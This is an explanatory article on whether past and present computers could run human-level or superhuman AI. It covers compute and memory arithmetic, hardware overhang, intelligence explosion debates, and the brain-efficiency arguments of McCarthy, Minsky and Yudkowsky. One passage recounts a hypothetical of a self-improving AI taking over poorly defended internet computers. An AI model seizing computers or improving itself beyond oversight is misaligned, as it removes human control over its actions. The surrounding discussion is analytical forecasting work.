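# Claims that existing computers already suffice for superhuman AI given the right algorithm

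## What the claim says and the quantities it depends on

Between the late 1990s and the 2010s, some artificial intelligence (AI) researchers and theorists held that the computers of their day could already run a mind at least as capable as a human's if someone knew the right program. Some of them said the same of much older machines. They saw the lack of that program as the obstacle to AI, and faster chips as helpful but not necessary. The rival view was that a computer must first match the processing power of the human brain. Forecasters who held this view estimated the brain's power and roughly when computers would reach it.

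"Existing hardware is enough" can mean several things, because a computer that could easily run a human-level AI might still be far too weak to develop one. A computer suffices to run a finished program if the program fits in the machine and runs at a useful speed. Developing the program takes more. Developers train today's leading AI systems rather than writing them line by line. In training, an automatic procedure adjusts billions of numbers, the system's parameters, until the system does well on a vast stock of examples, which takes far more calculation than any single use of the result. Developers also try a great many designs that fail before they find one that works, so a realistic research effort needs enough computing power for the failures too.

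The claim also depends on the kind of mind in question. In *How Long Before Superintelligence?*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (1998) reserved the word "superintelligence" for an intellect much smarter than the best human brains in practically every field, including social skills. Human-level AI is a lower bar, usually something like the ability to do most of the intellectual jobs that people do. Part of the difference is speed, since a program, unlike a brain, can be moved to a faster machine. Salamon (2011), then at the Singularity Institute, a nonprofit concerned about advanced AI, argued that if software is the bottleneck, then by the time it is designed there may be hardware that runs it far faster than a human thinks. Anyone who believes that a human-level program would use only a small fraction of an existing computer must therefore also accept that the computer could run a mind at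 superhuman speed, though this leaves open whether that mind would also think more deeply.

The claim also depends on what "existing" means. Different speakers have used it for the computers of 1970, 1996, 2008 or today. In *Why early singularities are softer* (2010), Anders Sandberg, a researcher at Oxford, estimated that hardware capacity had grown by a factor of a billion since 1970. Saying that a 1970 computer would suffice is therefore a much stronger claim than saying the same of a 2010 computer. It also matters who has access to the computer. Bostrom estimated when the best experimental supercomputers would match a low estimate of the brain's computing power, but he warned that researchers working on general AI might wait up to another decade for machines that powerful.

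Whether existing computers suffice is a separate question from whether anyone will find the right algorithm. A commenter in an online forum thought it pretty likely that the hardware of the day could in theory run a mind of roughly human level or above. But the commenter noted that a competent engineer sent back to ancient Greece could also build amazing devices with the technology of the time, which doesn't mean the Greeks were about to invent them. The engineer would bring two thousand years of other people's results, many from experiments with better instruments than the Greeks had.

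As a closer comparison, the same commenter noted that someone in 1700 might conceivably have built an internal combustion engine, but the job became steadily easier as measuring and manufacturing tools improved. Similarly, more computing power may widen the range of designs that work until somebody stumbles on one. A person can thus accept that old computers would suffice and still expect progress in AI to follow progress in hardware. The comparison with the engineer also favors the claim more than it seems to, because we know that the engineer's devices are possible with Greek materials to the extent that we understand exactly how they work, while nobody had a program for a human-level mind to inspect. The human brain proves only that such a mind is possible with as much hardware as the brain has.

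### Compute, memory, and training against running

Compute is the amount of calculation that a task uses or that a machine can deliver. The usual unit of total work is the FLOP, one arithmetic operation, such as an addition or multiplication, on decimal numbers. Speed is measured in FLOP per second (FLOP/s), so a job of 10^15 FLOP takes a thousand seconds on a machine that delivers 10^12 FLOP/s. Older writing on AI often gives speed in MIPS (millions of instructions per second), a similar measure that uses instructions rather than FLOP as the unit of work. An order of magnitude is a factor of ten.

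The claim has to include speed, because any general-purpose computer with enough memory can eventually carry out any calculation that a faster one can. Without a speed requirement, the claim would be nearly trivial, since a machine that took a century to answer a question would satisfy it.

For example, a language model, the kind of AI system behind today's chatbots, produces text one word-piece (a short word or a fragment of a longer one) at a time. In the standard design, each parameter is used in about one multiplication and one addition per word-piece, so a model with N parameters needs about 2N FLOP per word-piece. A model with 7 billion parameters, which is small by current standards, therefore needs about 14 billion FLOP per word-piece. Producing ten word-pieces a second, which is faster than most people read, requires about 1.4 × 10^11 FLOP/s.

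Bostrom gave the speed of the fastest supercomputer in December 1997 as 1.5 × 10^12 operations per second. If those operations count as FLOP and none were wasted, the machine could have generated about a hundred word-pieces a second with this model.

Training the model takes far more compute than running it. For each word-piece of training text, the procedure runs the model forwards and then works backwards through it to calculate how each parameter should change. The backward pass takes about twice as much compute as the forward one, which makes the total roughly 6N FLOP per word-piece. Training on a trillion word-pieces therefore takes 4.2 × 10^22 FLOP, which would have occupied the 1997 supercomputer for almost nine hundred years. By this count, the machine was far too slow to train the model, although it was more than fast enough to run it. The example covers only one modest model and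 one way of training, so it doesn't establish how much compute a human-level mind needs for either job, or whether another method of learning would make training practical on such a machine.

Memory is a separate limit. At two bytes per parameter, the 7-billion-parameter model takes up 14 gigabytes, and the computer has to read all of it for each word-piece. A home computer of the late 1990s typically had a few tens of megabytes of working memory. Its owner could keep the parameters on a disk, but if the disk delivered 10 megabytes a second, reading them once would take 23 minutes, so the model would produce two or three word-pieces an hour however fast the processor was.

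Bostrom considered the memory needed for brain simulation and concluded that speed was the tighter constraint. Computers had long had about one byte of memory for each operation per second, and a simulation that handled every neuron separately would run short of operations before it ran short of bytes. But Bostrom found that if a method needed a thousand times fewer operations, memory would become the tighter constraint, with the need for speed perhaps ten times below the need for memory. Bostrom expected the same shortcuts to save memory too, and so set the problem aside. The problem deserves more attention when the claim is that a clever enough program needs very little hardware, because a better algorithm may cut the number of steps enormously but the computer must still store whatever the mind knows.

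### Why the question mattered

This claim came up mostly in arguments about whether an intelligence explosion is possible. In such an explosion, an AI good enough at AI research could improve AI systems, which would then be better at improving AI systems, and so on until they far surpassed any human. If each round needs faster chips, the process can move only as fast as industry can design them and build the factories to make them. If existing computers can already run a superhuman AI, an AI could reach that level through better programming alone.

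Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) takes up a current version of the question by asking what would happen if AI systems took over all AI research and development while the stock of chips stayed fixed. It concludes that they could plausibly produce dramatically more advanced systems within months. It also identifies two compute constraints that could slow this progress. A fixed stock of chips limits how many experiments can run at once, and training each new generation may take months. Forethought thinks both are probably surmountable, because better algorithms reduce the compute that experiments and training need. But these constraints show why having enough compute to run a superhuman AI does not determine how quickly an AI could improve itself to that level.

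Other doubts concern how anyone, human or machine, would find a superhuman program. In *Q&A with Michael Littman on risks from AI*, Littman, who works on machines that learn from reward, put the chance that a human-level AI would modify itself into a massively superhuman one within five years at essentially zero. Littman raised the estimate to 1% for an AI running at human speed with a very fast internet connection, because five years "is enough for some experimentation". Littman thought intelligence involves trying things in the world and seeing what works, and did not think introspection could turbocharge it. This view is compatible with the claim that a superhuman program would fit on an old computer.

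### Hardware overhang

Hardware overhang is a situation in which much more computing power is available than the best possible program for a task would need. An early formal treatment came from Shulman and Sandberg (2010), in *Implications of a software-limited singularity*, a paper for a conference on computing and philosophy in Munich. ("Singularity" here is more or less another word for the intelligence explosion and its aftermath.)

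Their target was an argument that several well-known forecasters had made in some form. Its premises are that processing power beyond that of the human brain will be cheap within a few decades, and that the software for human-level AI will probably follow within two decades of that. Its conclusion is that human-level AI will probably arrive before 2060. Critics usually attack the step from cheap hardware to software, and Sandberg's summary of the talk concedes a good deal to them. In many domains the link between better hardware and better AI was "pretty weak, but not non-existent". Chess, computer vision and text processing had all gained from faster machines, but better software often seemed to bring larger improvements. Sandberg suspected a serial bottleneck, because AI needs rare insights and each experiment has to wait for the results of the one before. On this view, ten thousand people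 working for one year probably cannot achieve more than a thousand people working for ten.

Shulman and Sandberg then asked how much spare hardware there would be when the first human-level AI ran. If hardware is the constraint, researchers will build the AI about as soon as they can afford a big enough machine, and that machine will have little capacity to spare. The supply of new hardware will then limit further growth. If software is the constraint, hardware will keep improving long after it passes the necessary level, and there will be enough to run many copies once researchers have the insight they need. If computing power per dollar doubles every eighteen months and the program arrives ten years after a project could first have afforded to run it, the same money would run about a hundred copies. After a twenty-year delay, it would run about ten thousand, or fewer copies at higher speed.

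From this Sandberg concluded that an early explosion would be comparatively gentle and a late one sharp, and that it is hard to argue coherently for one that is both late and smooth. A sharp explosion looked dangerous because it would leave little time to make the AIs docile and would reward whoever moved first. *Why we need friendly AI* (2014) described the same worry for general readers under the name "computing overhang", in which AIs would soon outnumber people and might think thousands or millions of times faster.

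The reasoning is sound if we assume that the software, when it comes, will need little computing power by the standards of the day. But the first human-level AI could be so inefficient that it needs the full capacity of the world's largest computers, however late it arrives. An overhang would still exist, in the sense that a much more efficient program was possible, but nobody could exploit it until someone, perhaps the AI itself, found that program.

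Training, however, can create an overhang. *Measuring hardware overhang*, a forum post, locates the danger in systems that take a lot of compute to build but little to run, since a finished system can then spread over many comparatively slow machines. The 7-billion-parameter model above is a system of this kind. Even a project that needs all its hardware for training has an overhang once training stops, because the chips are then free to run copies.

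Some people concluded from this that AI should be developed as fast as possible, so that the most capable systems always use most of the available hardware and no breakthrough can suddenly put a large unused supply to work. *Isn't it important to race ahead because of "hardware overhang"?*, from the online companion to Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, rejects this idea. It argues that an AI that needed a large share of the world's computing power might still be clever enough to discover algorithms and chip designs that quickly led to a thousand faster AIs. It adds that Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, gave the overhang argument as a reason for haste in 2023 and then rushed to build far more hardware.

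There is some doubt about whether the concept of an overhang is worth keeping. AI Impacts' *Hardware overhang* defines it as having enough hardware to run many powerful systems when the software arrives. LessWrong's *Computing Overhang* defines it by new algorithms that use existing computing power far more efficiently than the old ones did. In *Superintelligence 6: Intelligence explosion kinetics*, a discussion of Bostrom's later book *Superintelligence*, one reader objected that overhangs are one-off events and have probably been used up already. That may be right about hardware that stood idle for lack of interest in AI, but it is much harder to know about hardware running inefficient programs, since nobody knows how good the best program would be.

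*Taboo “compute overhang”*, another forum post, goes further. When its author asked friends what the term meant, the most common answer was that enough hardware for human-level AI already exists. The author thought this notion useless because, with arbitrarily good methods, very little hardware would be enough even to train such an AI, so no prediction or decision depends on whether the hardware already exists. As an objection to the bare claim of possibility, this seems to me fair but too quick to assume that arbitrarily good methods could do so much with so little hardware, which is the point in dispute.

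One commenter replied that the notion becomes useful once it includes the probability that researchers are one or a few easy-to-find insights away from building human-level AI with far less compute than the largest training runs use. The commenter admitted that this is fuzzy, since even someone who knew every possible design would not know how long people would take to find the good ones.

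## Who said existing computers were enough, and which computers they meant

### The computers of about 1970

John McCarthy, the Stanford computer scientist who gave artificial intelligence its name, thought that "the computers of 30 years ago were fast enough" to be intelligent and that people just didn't know how to program them. He gave this opinion in *What Is Artificial Intelligence?* (McCarthy, 2007), which answers common questions about the field for lay readers. He noted that some people think AI needs much faster computers as well as new ideas. He gave no calculation and named no machine, and he warned at the start of the article that not all of its opinions were the consensus among AI researchers.

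McCarthy's "30 years" refers to computers from about 1970, not 1977, because the sentence in the 2007 article appears word for word in the article's older text, *What Is Artificial Intelligence?* (2000). The computers may be slightly older, because the 2000 text mentions the most commonly used textbook "in 1997", which suggests that McCarthy drafted parts of it in the late 1990s. He revised other passages for 2007 but left the "30 years" unchanged, perhaps through oversight.

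It is also unclear how intelligent a program McCarthy had in mind. In the article, he defines intelligence as the computational part of the ability to achieve goals in the world, and says it comes in varying kinds and degrees. He describes the ultimate aim of AI as programs that solve problems and achieve goals as well as humans. He probably meant that a 1970 computer could have met that aim, but he did not say it could have surpassed humans.

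McCarthy's reasoning appears in an earlier answer comparing people with computers. The psychologist Arthur Jensen had suggested that all normal humans have the same intellectual mechanisms and differ only quantitatively, which McCarthy took to mean in speed, short-term memory and the ability to form lasting memories. McCarthy thought the reverse was true of AI. Programs had "plenty of speed and memory", but they could do only what their designers understood well enough to write down, so a program might have abilities that children don't develop until their teens and lack others that a two-year-old has.

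McCarthy concluded from this that whenever people do better than computers at a task, or computers need a lot of computation to do as well as people, the programmers don't understand the mechanisms that would do the task efficiently. His main example was chess, where programs made up for missing mechanisms with enormous searches.

The rule fits many programs, but it assumes that everything people do well can be done by a mechanism that needs little computation. People may do well because their brains carry out a vast amount of computation that they don't notice. If so, a program that used just as much would not show that its programmers had misunderstood anything. McCarthy did not discuss how much computation the brain does. The article concedes that theory couldn't settle such questions, because success at solving problems seemed to depend on properties of the problems and methods that nobody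 had precisely identified, either in AI or in complexity theory (the study of how much computation problems require). So neither McCarthy nor anyone else could prove whether a 1970 computer was fast enough.

### The computers of the 1990s

Marvin Minsky, who cofounded the AI laboratory at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), made similar but usually weaker claims about newer machines. In *Future of AI Technology*, Minsky (1992) wrote that "modern hardware is so fast and reliable" that researchers could use almost any program they could create. This covers only the programs that people could create in 1992, which were nowhere near a human mind. A program that came closer might have needed a bigger computer.

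Minsky thought computers lacked common sense. No computer knew that you can pull something with a string but not push it, or that you can tie a package with string but not eat the string. Within minutes, a young child could list a hundred ways to use or not to use a string, and Minsky thought the same was true of ten thousand other common words.

Those numbers give a rough estimate of the memory common sense would need. Ten thousand words with a hundred facts each make a million facts, which would fill 100 megabytes at 100 bytes per fact. A home computer of the mid-1990s could keep that much on its disk, but not in its working memory. The machines McCarthy had in mind had far less memory. In 1970 his laboratory at Stanford used a PDP-10, a large shared computer whose processor could address only about 1.2 megabytes of working memory. Disks of the early 1970s could have held the facts, but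 they were slow, and the program would have had to read from them continually. A clever encoding might shrink the total, and a program might work out many of the facts from a smaller number of principles. But the estimate covers only the everyday uses of common words, and an adult knows much more than that. For a 1970 computer, then, memory looks like at least as serious an obstacle as speed.

Minsky went further a few years later. In *Chapter 8 "Smart Machines"*, Minsky (1996) complained that psychologists had neglected elaborate theories of the mind, such as those of Freud and Piaget, because they couldn't test them in controlled experiments on people. Now, he said, "our computers are powerful enough to simulate such artificial minds", as long as we can describe the minds clearly enough to program them. He doesn't hedge the claim about computing power, but he is discussing how to test psychological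 theories. He names no machine, and doesn't say whether the simulated minds would be as capable as a person or run at a useful speed.

Minsky also thought that an artificial mind would need many methods, a great deal of knowledge, and some way of choosing among the methods, rather than a single right algorithm. He saw the brain similarly, as a "kludge", an engineer's word for a makeshift solution, with hundreds of parts that do different things and often correct one another's faults. On this view, the software that existing computers lacked would be very large and take a lot of engineering. It might still run on a modest machine, because a mind with hundreds of methods need not use them all at once.

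In the 2010 NOVA interview *Artificial Intelligence Pioneer*, Minsky discussed the 1956 Dartmouth conference, usually regarded as the start of AI research. The interviewer said that the participants had expected true AI within ten or fifteen years. Minsky recalled that they had hoped for it within thirty or forty, and added, "I still think that could have happened." On that timeline, machines would have become about as smart as a person between 1986 and 1996. Minsky blamed the failure on the decline of basic research. He said that the great laboratories had disappeared, companies could no longer start projects that would take ten years to pay off, and almost none of his students could become professors after the 1970s.

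Minsky did not list slow computers among these causes, which suggests he thought the hardware of 1986 to 1996 would have been enough. But he didn't say so, and a world that spent more on AI research might also have built better computers for it. The interview is therefore much weaker evidence of his view than the 1996 statement.

### A desktop computer

Yudkowsky, then at the Singularity Institute, was more specific about the machine. In late 2008 he was debating the economist Robin Hanson online about how sudden and how local an intelligence explosion would be. On 2 December, under Hanson's post about the future of manufacturing, Yudkowsky said he had forgotten to write a post on what was wrong with calculations of "human-equivalent computing power", and left a quick comment instead.

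The comment was about Hans Moravec, a roboticist whose 1988 book forecast how fast the computers of 2008 would be and argued that the supercomputers among them would match the human brain. Yudkowsky thought the speed forecast was more or less right, but he was less sure about the match with the brain. He wrote that AI theory was in such a sad state that there was no evidence against the claim, but he suspected that Moravec had overestimated the computing power needed. Yudkowsky thought that one could build a mind of roughly human "formidability" on a desktop computer of 2008, "or maybe even a desktop computer from 1996", and that a superintelligent designer could probably fit one on something substantially smaller. His reasons, given in half a sentence, were that evolution had designed the brain poorly and that neurons are slow.

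He then added, "Just a very rough eyeball estimate, no real numbers behind it." *Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM*, a later review of the debate, shortens this to a "rough estimate", which makes it sound more like the result of a calculation than it was. It also points out that the general idea was "thoroughly and deliberately integrated" into Yudkowsky's thinking. He said repeatedly that better algorithms mattered more than more hardware, and he attributed most of the difference between humans and chimpanzees to algorithms, despite the difference in brain size. So it seems fair to treat his general view as carefully considered and his choice of a 1996 desktop as a guess.

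### How far short the machines fall

The more computing power a human mind needs, the bolder these claims are. In *When will computer hardware match the human brain?*, Moravec (1998) estimated that it needs about 100 million MIPS, or 10^14 operations per second, and expected cheap machines to reach that level in the 2020s. The table compares his estimate with computers that fit the statements above.

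McCarthy and Yudkowsky named no models, so the machines in the table are typical or leading examples from the right years. The PDP-10's speed is a typical one, the 1997 supercomputer's is Bostrom's figure, and the 2008 supercomputer's is its score on a standard test. The other desktop and early supercomputer speeds are theoretical peaks calculated from the processors' clock rates and designs. For example, the 1996 desktop has a 200-megahertz Pentium that can start two instructions per clock tick, and the 2008 desktop has four 3-gigahertz cores that can each do eight arithmetic operations per tick.

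| Machine | Year | Whose claim it fits | Operations per second | Orders of magnitude below 10^14 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PDP-10 | about 1970 | McCarthy | 5 × 10^5 | 8.3 |
| CDC 7600, a leading supercomputer | 1969 | McCarthy | 3.6 × 10^7 | 6.4 |
| Cray-1, a leading supercomputer | 1976 | McCarthy, if "30 years ago" counts from 2007 | 1.6 × 10^8 | 5.8 |
| Desktop computer | 1996 | Yudkowsky ("maybe") | 4 × 10^8 | 5.4 |
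| Desktop computer | 2008 | Yudkowsky | 10^11 | 3 |
| Fastest supercomputer | 1997 | for comparison | 1.5 × 10^12 | 1.8 |
| Fastest supercomputer (Roadrunner) | 2008 | for comparison | 10^15 | none (1 above) |

The differences are accurate only to about an order of magnitude, because real programs rarely reach a processor's peak speed and the table mixes instructions with arithmetic operations. But the gaps are larger than that error. By Moravec's estimate, McCarthy's program would have had about one three-millionth of the brain's computing power on the CDC 7600, or one two-hundred-millionth on the PDP-10. Yudkowsky's would have had a thousandth on a 2008 desktop, or about one 250,000th on a 1996 one. A desktop with one of the best graphics cards of 2008 could reach about 10^12 operations per second, which would narrow the 2008 gap from a thousandfold to a hundredfold.

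Whether McCarthy meant 1970 or 1977 makes little difference here, because the Cray-1 was only four or five times as fast as the CDC 7600. It matters far more whether he meant a laboratory's everyday computer or the fastest in the world. The shortfalls in the table also depend on Moravec's estimate. If the brain needs ten times as much computing power as he thought, every shortfall would be ten times as large.

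Roadrunner, in the last row, was at the Los Alamos nuclear weapons laboratory and was about ten times as fast as Moravec's estimate required. Anyone who accepted the estimate had to accept that a computer able to run a human-level mind existed in 2008. By then Yudkowsky and Moravec disagreed about how small a computer would be enough, and so about whether an ordinary researcher already owned one.

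None of these statements is a claim that an existing computer could run a mind more capable than a human's, but they allow for a faster one. If a 1996 desktop could run a roughly human mind, the 2008 desktop in the table could run the same mind up to 240 times faster, provided the program could divide its work among the processor's cores.

### What they said about finding the program

Nobody in this group took fast hardware as a sign that AI was close. McCarthy wrote that most AI researchers thought the field needed new fundamental ideas, so nobody could predict when human-level intelligence would come. Some researchers studied human minds, and others studied the common-sense problems the world presents. McCarthy expected both approaches to succeed eventually: "It is a race, but both racers seem to be walking." He also thought an AI might one day raise its own intelligence by thinking about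 AI, but that no existing program was good enough to begin.

McCarthy hardly considered how much computing power researchers might need to find the ideas. That is understandable if people write the program by hand, because then they need a computer mainly to check their work. But McCarthy also expected that somebody would eventually build a "child machine", which would learn by reading and from experience. He did not say whether the computers of 1970 would also have been fast enough for that learning.

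Minsky himself gives hardware some of the credit for discovery. Modern computers arrived around 1950, but he says that AI only really began to grow in the 1960s, when faster machines with more memory became available. Theoretical progress began to slow in the late 1970s, although computers kept improving. This fits the idea that researchers need a certain amount of computing power to get started, but that more doesn't help much after that without better ideas.

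In 2008 Yudkowsky was just as doubtful that more hardware would make up for a bad program. He wrote that he would not fear Cyc, a project to give a computer common sense by entering facts by hand, even on a computer the size of the Moon. He also said that researchers working on designs for general AI at the time were mostly getting no results, because they lacked insight. According to *Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM*, the Singularity Institute was openly seeking money in 2006 to build a self-improving AI itself. A small nonprofit could hope to do this only if the job didn't require a giant computer, so the question had some practical importance for Yudkowsky. But he didn't claim to know when anyone would succeed, saying, "I don't know which decade and you don't know either."

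Yudkowsky also recognized that too little hardware could hold back an AI's development. In a post on the same day as the desktop comment, he imagined a half-finished AI running on a thousand processors. It could improve itself, but so slowly that the changes it already had in mind would take another fifty years. It might then take over poorly defended computers on the internet. Yudkowsky thought that even if ten thousand times more computing power made it only ten times faster at improving itself, that would be quite a speedup. This AI needs far more hardware than a desktop because its program is still bad, so the example is consistent with his estimate for a finished mind. But that estimate gives little indication of how large a computer someone would need to develop one. Elsewhere in the exchange with Hanson, which continued until 2013, he accepted that a large agency might develop the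 first such AI on huge amounts of hardware from the start.

*Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM* quotes Hanson as thinking it much more likely that AI normally succeeds when hardware becomes cheap enough for people to apply old methods more vigorously, with new designs deserving only a little of the credit. He expected future superintelligences to get their abilities mainly from vast amounts of mental content and computing resources. That expectation counts against a small computer ever running a superhuman mind, not only against someone soon finding a way to do it.

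By 2021 Yudkowsky had moved some way towards Hanson's view of how AI would arrive. In a written conversation about the pace of AI progress (Christiano and Yudkowsky 2021), Holden Karnofsky, then a head of the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, asked whether Yudkowsky still expected a sudden jump to AI that needed only a little computing power. Karnofsky's example was a group that spent between one and ten million dollars a year and overtook laboratories that spent more than a billion. Yudkowsky replied on 5 November that this was still "very much allowed in principle" but no longer what he mainly expected. He said that many of the interesting results of the time had come from people who used huge amounts of computing power, which had been much less true in 2008, and that if AI arrived soon, it would probably arrive in the same way. He now thought it likelier that some new idea would make a previously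 impossible step possible "with a lot of computing power".

Yudkowsky had changed his mind about what it would take to discover the right algorithm, but he did not withdraw the estimate about the desktop. He attributed the need for so much computing power to researchers' limits rather than to any basic fact about computer science. But he added that "cognitive limitations are also facts and often stable ones", which is a reason to expect the need to last.

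Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who expected steadier progress than Yudkowsky did, accepted part of the argument that AI could need few resources. He said in passing that AI systems would be good at science with far fewer resources than humans or chimpanzees use, because evolution had not selected either species for science. He did not give a figure or say whether he meant computing power in particular. But he also thought that a year of software progress was worth perhaps a doubling of hardware, so anyone who wanted to compete would still use a lot of hardware.

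## The argument that evolution built the brain inefficiently

When Yudkowsky guessed in 2008 that a desktop computer might be enough for a human-level mind, he gave two reasons: evolution designed the brain badly, and neurons are slow. He expanded on them over the next thirteen years, though never all in one place. Put together from several of his writings, the argument goes roughly like this:

1. Evolution changes a design by small steps and cannot scrap it and start again, so it leaves in place a lot of waste that an engineer would remove.
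2. A neuron sends at most a few hundred signals a second. The brain must therefore do in parallel, with billions of neurons, what a fast serial machine (one that does one thing after another) could do in a few steps.
3. General reasoning is recent by evolutionary standards, so evolution has had little time to improve it.
4. Human brains are only about four times the size of chimpanzee brains, yet people can do vastly more. Most of the difference must lie in the brain's algorithm rather than in the amount of hardware.
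5. Therefore a designer who understood how thinking works could get human ability from far less compute than the brain uses.

The premises don't establish how much less computation than the brain a better algorithm would need, and whether existing computers suffice depends on that amount. By Moravec's estimate, a 1996 desktop would need an algorithm about 250,000 times more efficient than the brain's.

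### Wasteful hardware and wasteful algorithms

The brain's parts may use more energy than necessary for each operation, or its algorithm may use more operations than necessary for each result. Only the second kind of inefficiency would support the claim that existing computers suffice, because it would mean that a better algorithm could produce the same results with fewer operations.

Suppose that the brain does 10^14 operations per second on 20 watts, and that its neurons use a million times more energy per operation than the best possible parts would. A machine built from those parts and running the same algorithm would draw only 20 microwatts, but it would still have to do 10^14 operations per second. The 1996 desktop, which does 4 × 10^8, would take nearly three days to reproduce one second of thought. Now suppose instead that neurons are as energy-efficient as physics allows, but that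 a better algorithm could produce the same thoughts with one 250,000th of the operations. Then the desktop could keep up with a person, even though its processor uses far more energy per operation than a neuron does.

In his 2021 essay *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines*, Yudkowsky argued from the inefficiency of the brain's hardware to the inefficiency of its software. Brains have to pump thousands of ions in and out of each stretch of nerve fiber before it can fire again, and he estimated that this makes their computation use about half a million times the minimum energy that thermodynamics allows. He added that neurons are much older than "the biological software for general intelligence", and concluded that this software would not be even 1% efficient.

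The analogy is reasonable. If evolution did so badly with neurons after hundreds of millions of years, it may well have done badly with something newer. But the figure of half a million is about energy, so it does not show that software could be improved as much, even though it is close to the saving that a 1996 desktop would need. For software, Yudkowsky gives only the 1%. A hundredfold saving would bring the brain's work down to 10^12 operations per second, about what a 2008 desktop with one of the best graphics cards could do. The 1996 desktop would need a further 2,500-fold saving. Yudkowsky's wording sets no upper limit on the saving, so it is consistent with his earlier guess but gives little reason to believe it.

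### Small steps and slow neurons

Hardly anyone disputes that evolution works by small steps, but we can't infer from this how wasteful the result will be. In his own essay, Yudkowsky says that ATP synthase, the enzyme that makes most of a cell's fuel, may be close to 100% efficient. He notes that it is over 1.5 billion years old and that all metabolism depends on it. Small steps can therefore lead almost to the best possible design if selection pressure is strong and lasts long enough, so the argument depends heavily on general reasoning having evolved recently.

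The slowness of neurons is a more specific reason to expect the brain's algorithm to be wasteful. In *Disjunctions, Antipredictions, Etc*, a post from the 2008 debate with Hanson, Yudkowsky contrasted "200Hz humans" with two-gigahertz processor cores, which run ten million times faster. At 200 signals a second, a thought that takes half a second can include at most 100 sequential steps.

Limiting the number of successive steps can enormously increase the total work. For example, a serial machine can find out whether an odd number of switches in a row of thirty are on by going along the row and flipping its answer between even and odd at every switch that is on. This takes thirty steps. In a circuit with only two layers, the first layer checks for particular patterns of switches and the second outputs whether any check succeeded. This circuit needs a separate check for each of the roughly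 537 million patterns with an odd number of switches on.

But the extra work disappears if the circuit has a few more layers. With five, it can compare the switches in pairs, then compare the results in pairs, and so on, using 29 comparisons in total. A brain that can take a hundred steps in half a second is closer to the five-layer circuit than to the two-layer one, and a person who thinks for an hour has time for several hundred thousand steps. So slow neurons are a good explanation of why people are bad at long, exact calculations, but a weaker reason to think that recognizing a face or understanding a sentence takes the brain far more operations than necessary.

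### How recent general reasoning is

In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, Yudkowsky (2013) gave examples of modern tasks for which the brain is poorly suited. People play chess with a visual system that evolved to spot tigers, and program computers with brains that evolved to make bows and arrows and outwit other people. Most cannot multiply two three-digit numbers in their heads. Many also fail the Wason selection task, a puzzle about which of four cards to turn over to test a simple rule, despite having about 10^14 processing elements. He admitted that no single study shows that the human mind is badly designed, and that his impression came from long familiarity with the field.

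Multiplication shows how inefficient the brain can be. Long multiplication of two three-digit numbers takes nine single-digit multiplications and some additions, or about thirty operations. If a person needs a minute to do it, their brain has used 6 × 10^15 operations by Moravec's estimate, or 200 trillion for each one required. If the brain were this inefficient at every task, a pocket calculator would be more than fast enough to match a human mind.

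The brain is probably much more efficient at seeing than at arithmetic. In *Brain Efficiency* (2022), Jacob Cannell, a programmer who works on graphics and deep learning (the training of artificial neural networks with many layers), argued that the brain is close to as efficient as a practical machine could be. He claimed this only for tasks that had mattered to evolution, such as vision, and conceded that the case for inefficiency is "quite strong" for recent tasks, such as multiplying large numbers. He also set aside the methods that people learn from their culture, including those they use to discover theories in physics. Yudkowsky and Cannell therefore agree about arithmetic. It is much less clear whether planning, conversation and scientific research, all of which a human-level mind would have to do, are more like arithmetic or more like vision.

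Quanta Magazine's *How Much Energy Does It Take to Think?* (2025) describes a review by the neuroscientist Sharna Jamadar and colleagues, who found that demanding mental tasks use only 5% more energy than rest. That figure may understate how much of the brain's computing power goes into reasoning, because a resting brain may be remembering, planning or daydreaming, and a demanding task may redirect activity that was already going on. Even if reasoning took only a twentieth of the brain's computing power and the rest were upkeep, leaving out the upkeep would reduce the computing power needed by a factor of twenty.

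Examples of bad design in the brain suggest that a better mind is possible, but they don't show that a mind could run on less compute. Yudkowsky used them mainly to argue that there is "great visible headroom for improvement over the human level". Giving a person a built-in calculator would improve their arithmetic with almost no extra compute. But it would not reduce the compute needed for vision, language and memory, and if those account for most of the brain's computation, the improved mind would still not fit on an old computer.

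### Chimpanzees and people

Yudkowsky's argument from chimpanzees rests on how long evolution took. *Australopithecus*, an early relative of humans, had a brain not much bigger than a chimpanzee's. He argued that if making that brain four times larger had been enough to produce a human, it would have taken much less than the roughly five million years it did, because organ size can change fast under strong selection. He concluded that most of that time must have gone into better algorithms. He also pointed out that John von Neumann, widely reputed to be among the cleverest people ever, did not seem to need a brain even twice the average size.

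Other animals confirm that a large brain is not enough for human abilities. By Cannell's figures, people have about 80 billion neurons and elephants about 250 billion. In the neocortex, the outer part of the brain that handles much of perception and thought, people have about 20 billion, and long-finned pilot whales have 37 billion. But these comparisons don't show that a large brain is unnecessary. To support the claim about old computers, an animal would need to have human abilities with very little brain hardware, and none does.

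Another argument Yudkowsky makes in the same paper supports the opposite conclusion. The brain uses about 20% of the body's energy. Suppose a mutation lets it do the same thinking with 19%. If extra thinking were worth little, the brain should shrink and save the energy. Human ancestors' brains grew instead, so he concluded that better algorithms had made additional brain tissue more valuable. He compared this to the Jevons paradox in economics, in which more efficient lighting leads people to use so much more light at home that they spend more on lighting than before.

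This is a good argument, but it suggests that better algorithms and more hardware work together. The human algorithm might have been much less powerful in a chimpanzee-sized brain. Large brains use a lot of energy and make childbirth more difficult, so natural selection is unlikely to have favored them if the same algorithm had worked nearly as well in a small one. Yudkowsky concluded only that human intelligence did not require a hundredfold increase in hardware, which is a weaker claim than that it could run on a 250,000th of the hardware it has.

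In 2008 he had used the fourfold difference in a slogan about hardware. If people have only four times the brain volume of chimpanzees, he wrote, "imagine an AI suddenly acquiring a thousand times as much power". The slogan is frightening only if the extra volume accounts for much of the human advantage, but the more it does, the worse the prospects for running a mind on a small machine. By 2013 he thought the size difference "tells us very little", since most of the change was in the algorithms. This is less an inconsistency than a sign of how little the comparison settles, because he had presented the slogan as one of several partly independent arguments and said he wouldn't find it compelling alone.

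Hanson accepted the facts but drew a different conclusion. According to *AIFoom Debate—conclusion?*, a forum post that tries to summarize the two positions, Hanson thought five million years was too short for evolution to have redesigned the brain much. Changes to its architecture could therefore account for only part of the difference between chimpanzees and people. Whatever the fourfold increase in brain size leaves unexplained is not necessarily due to a better algorithm, because people also have language, large populations and a culture that accumulates.

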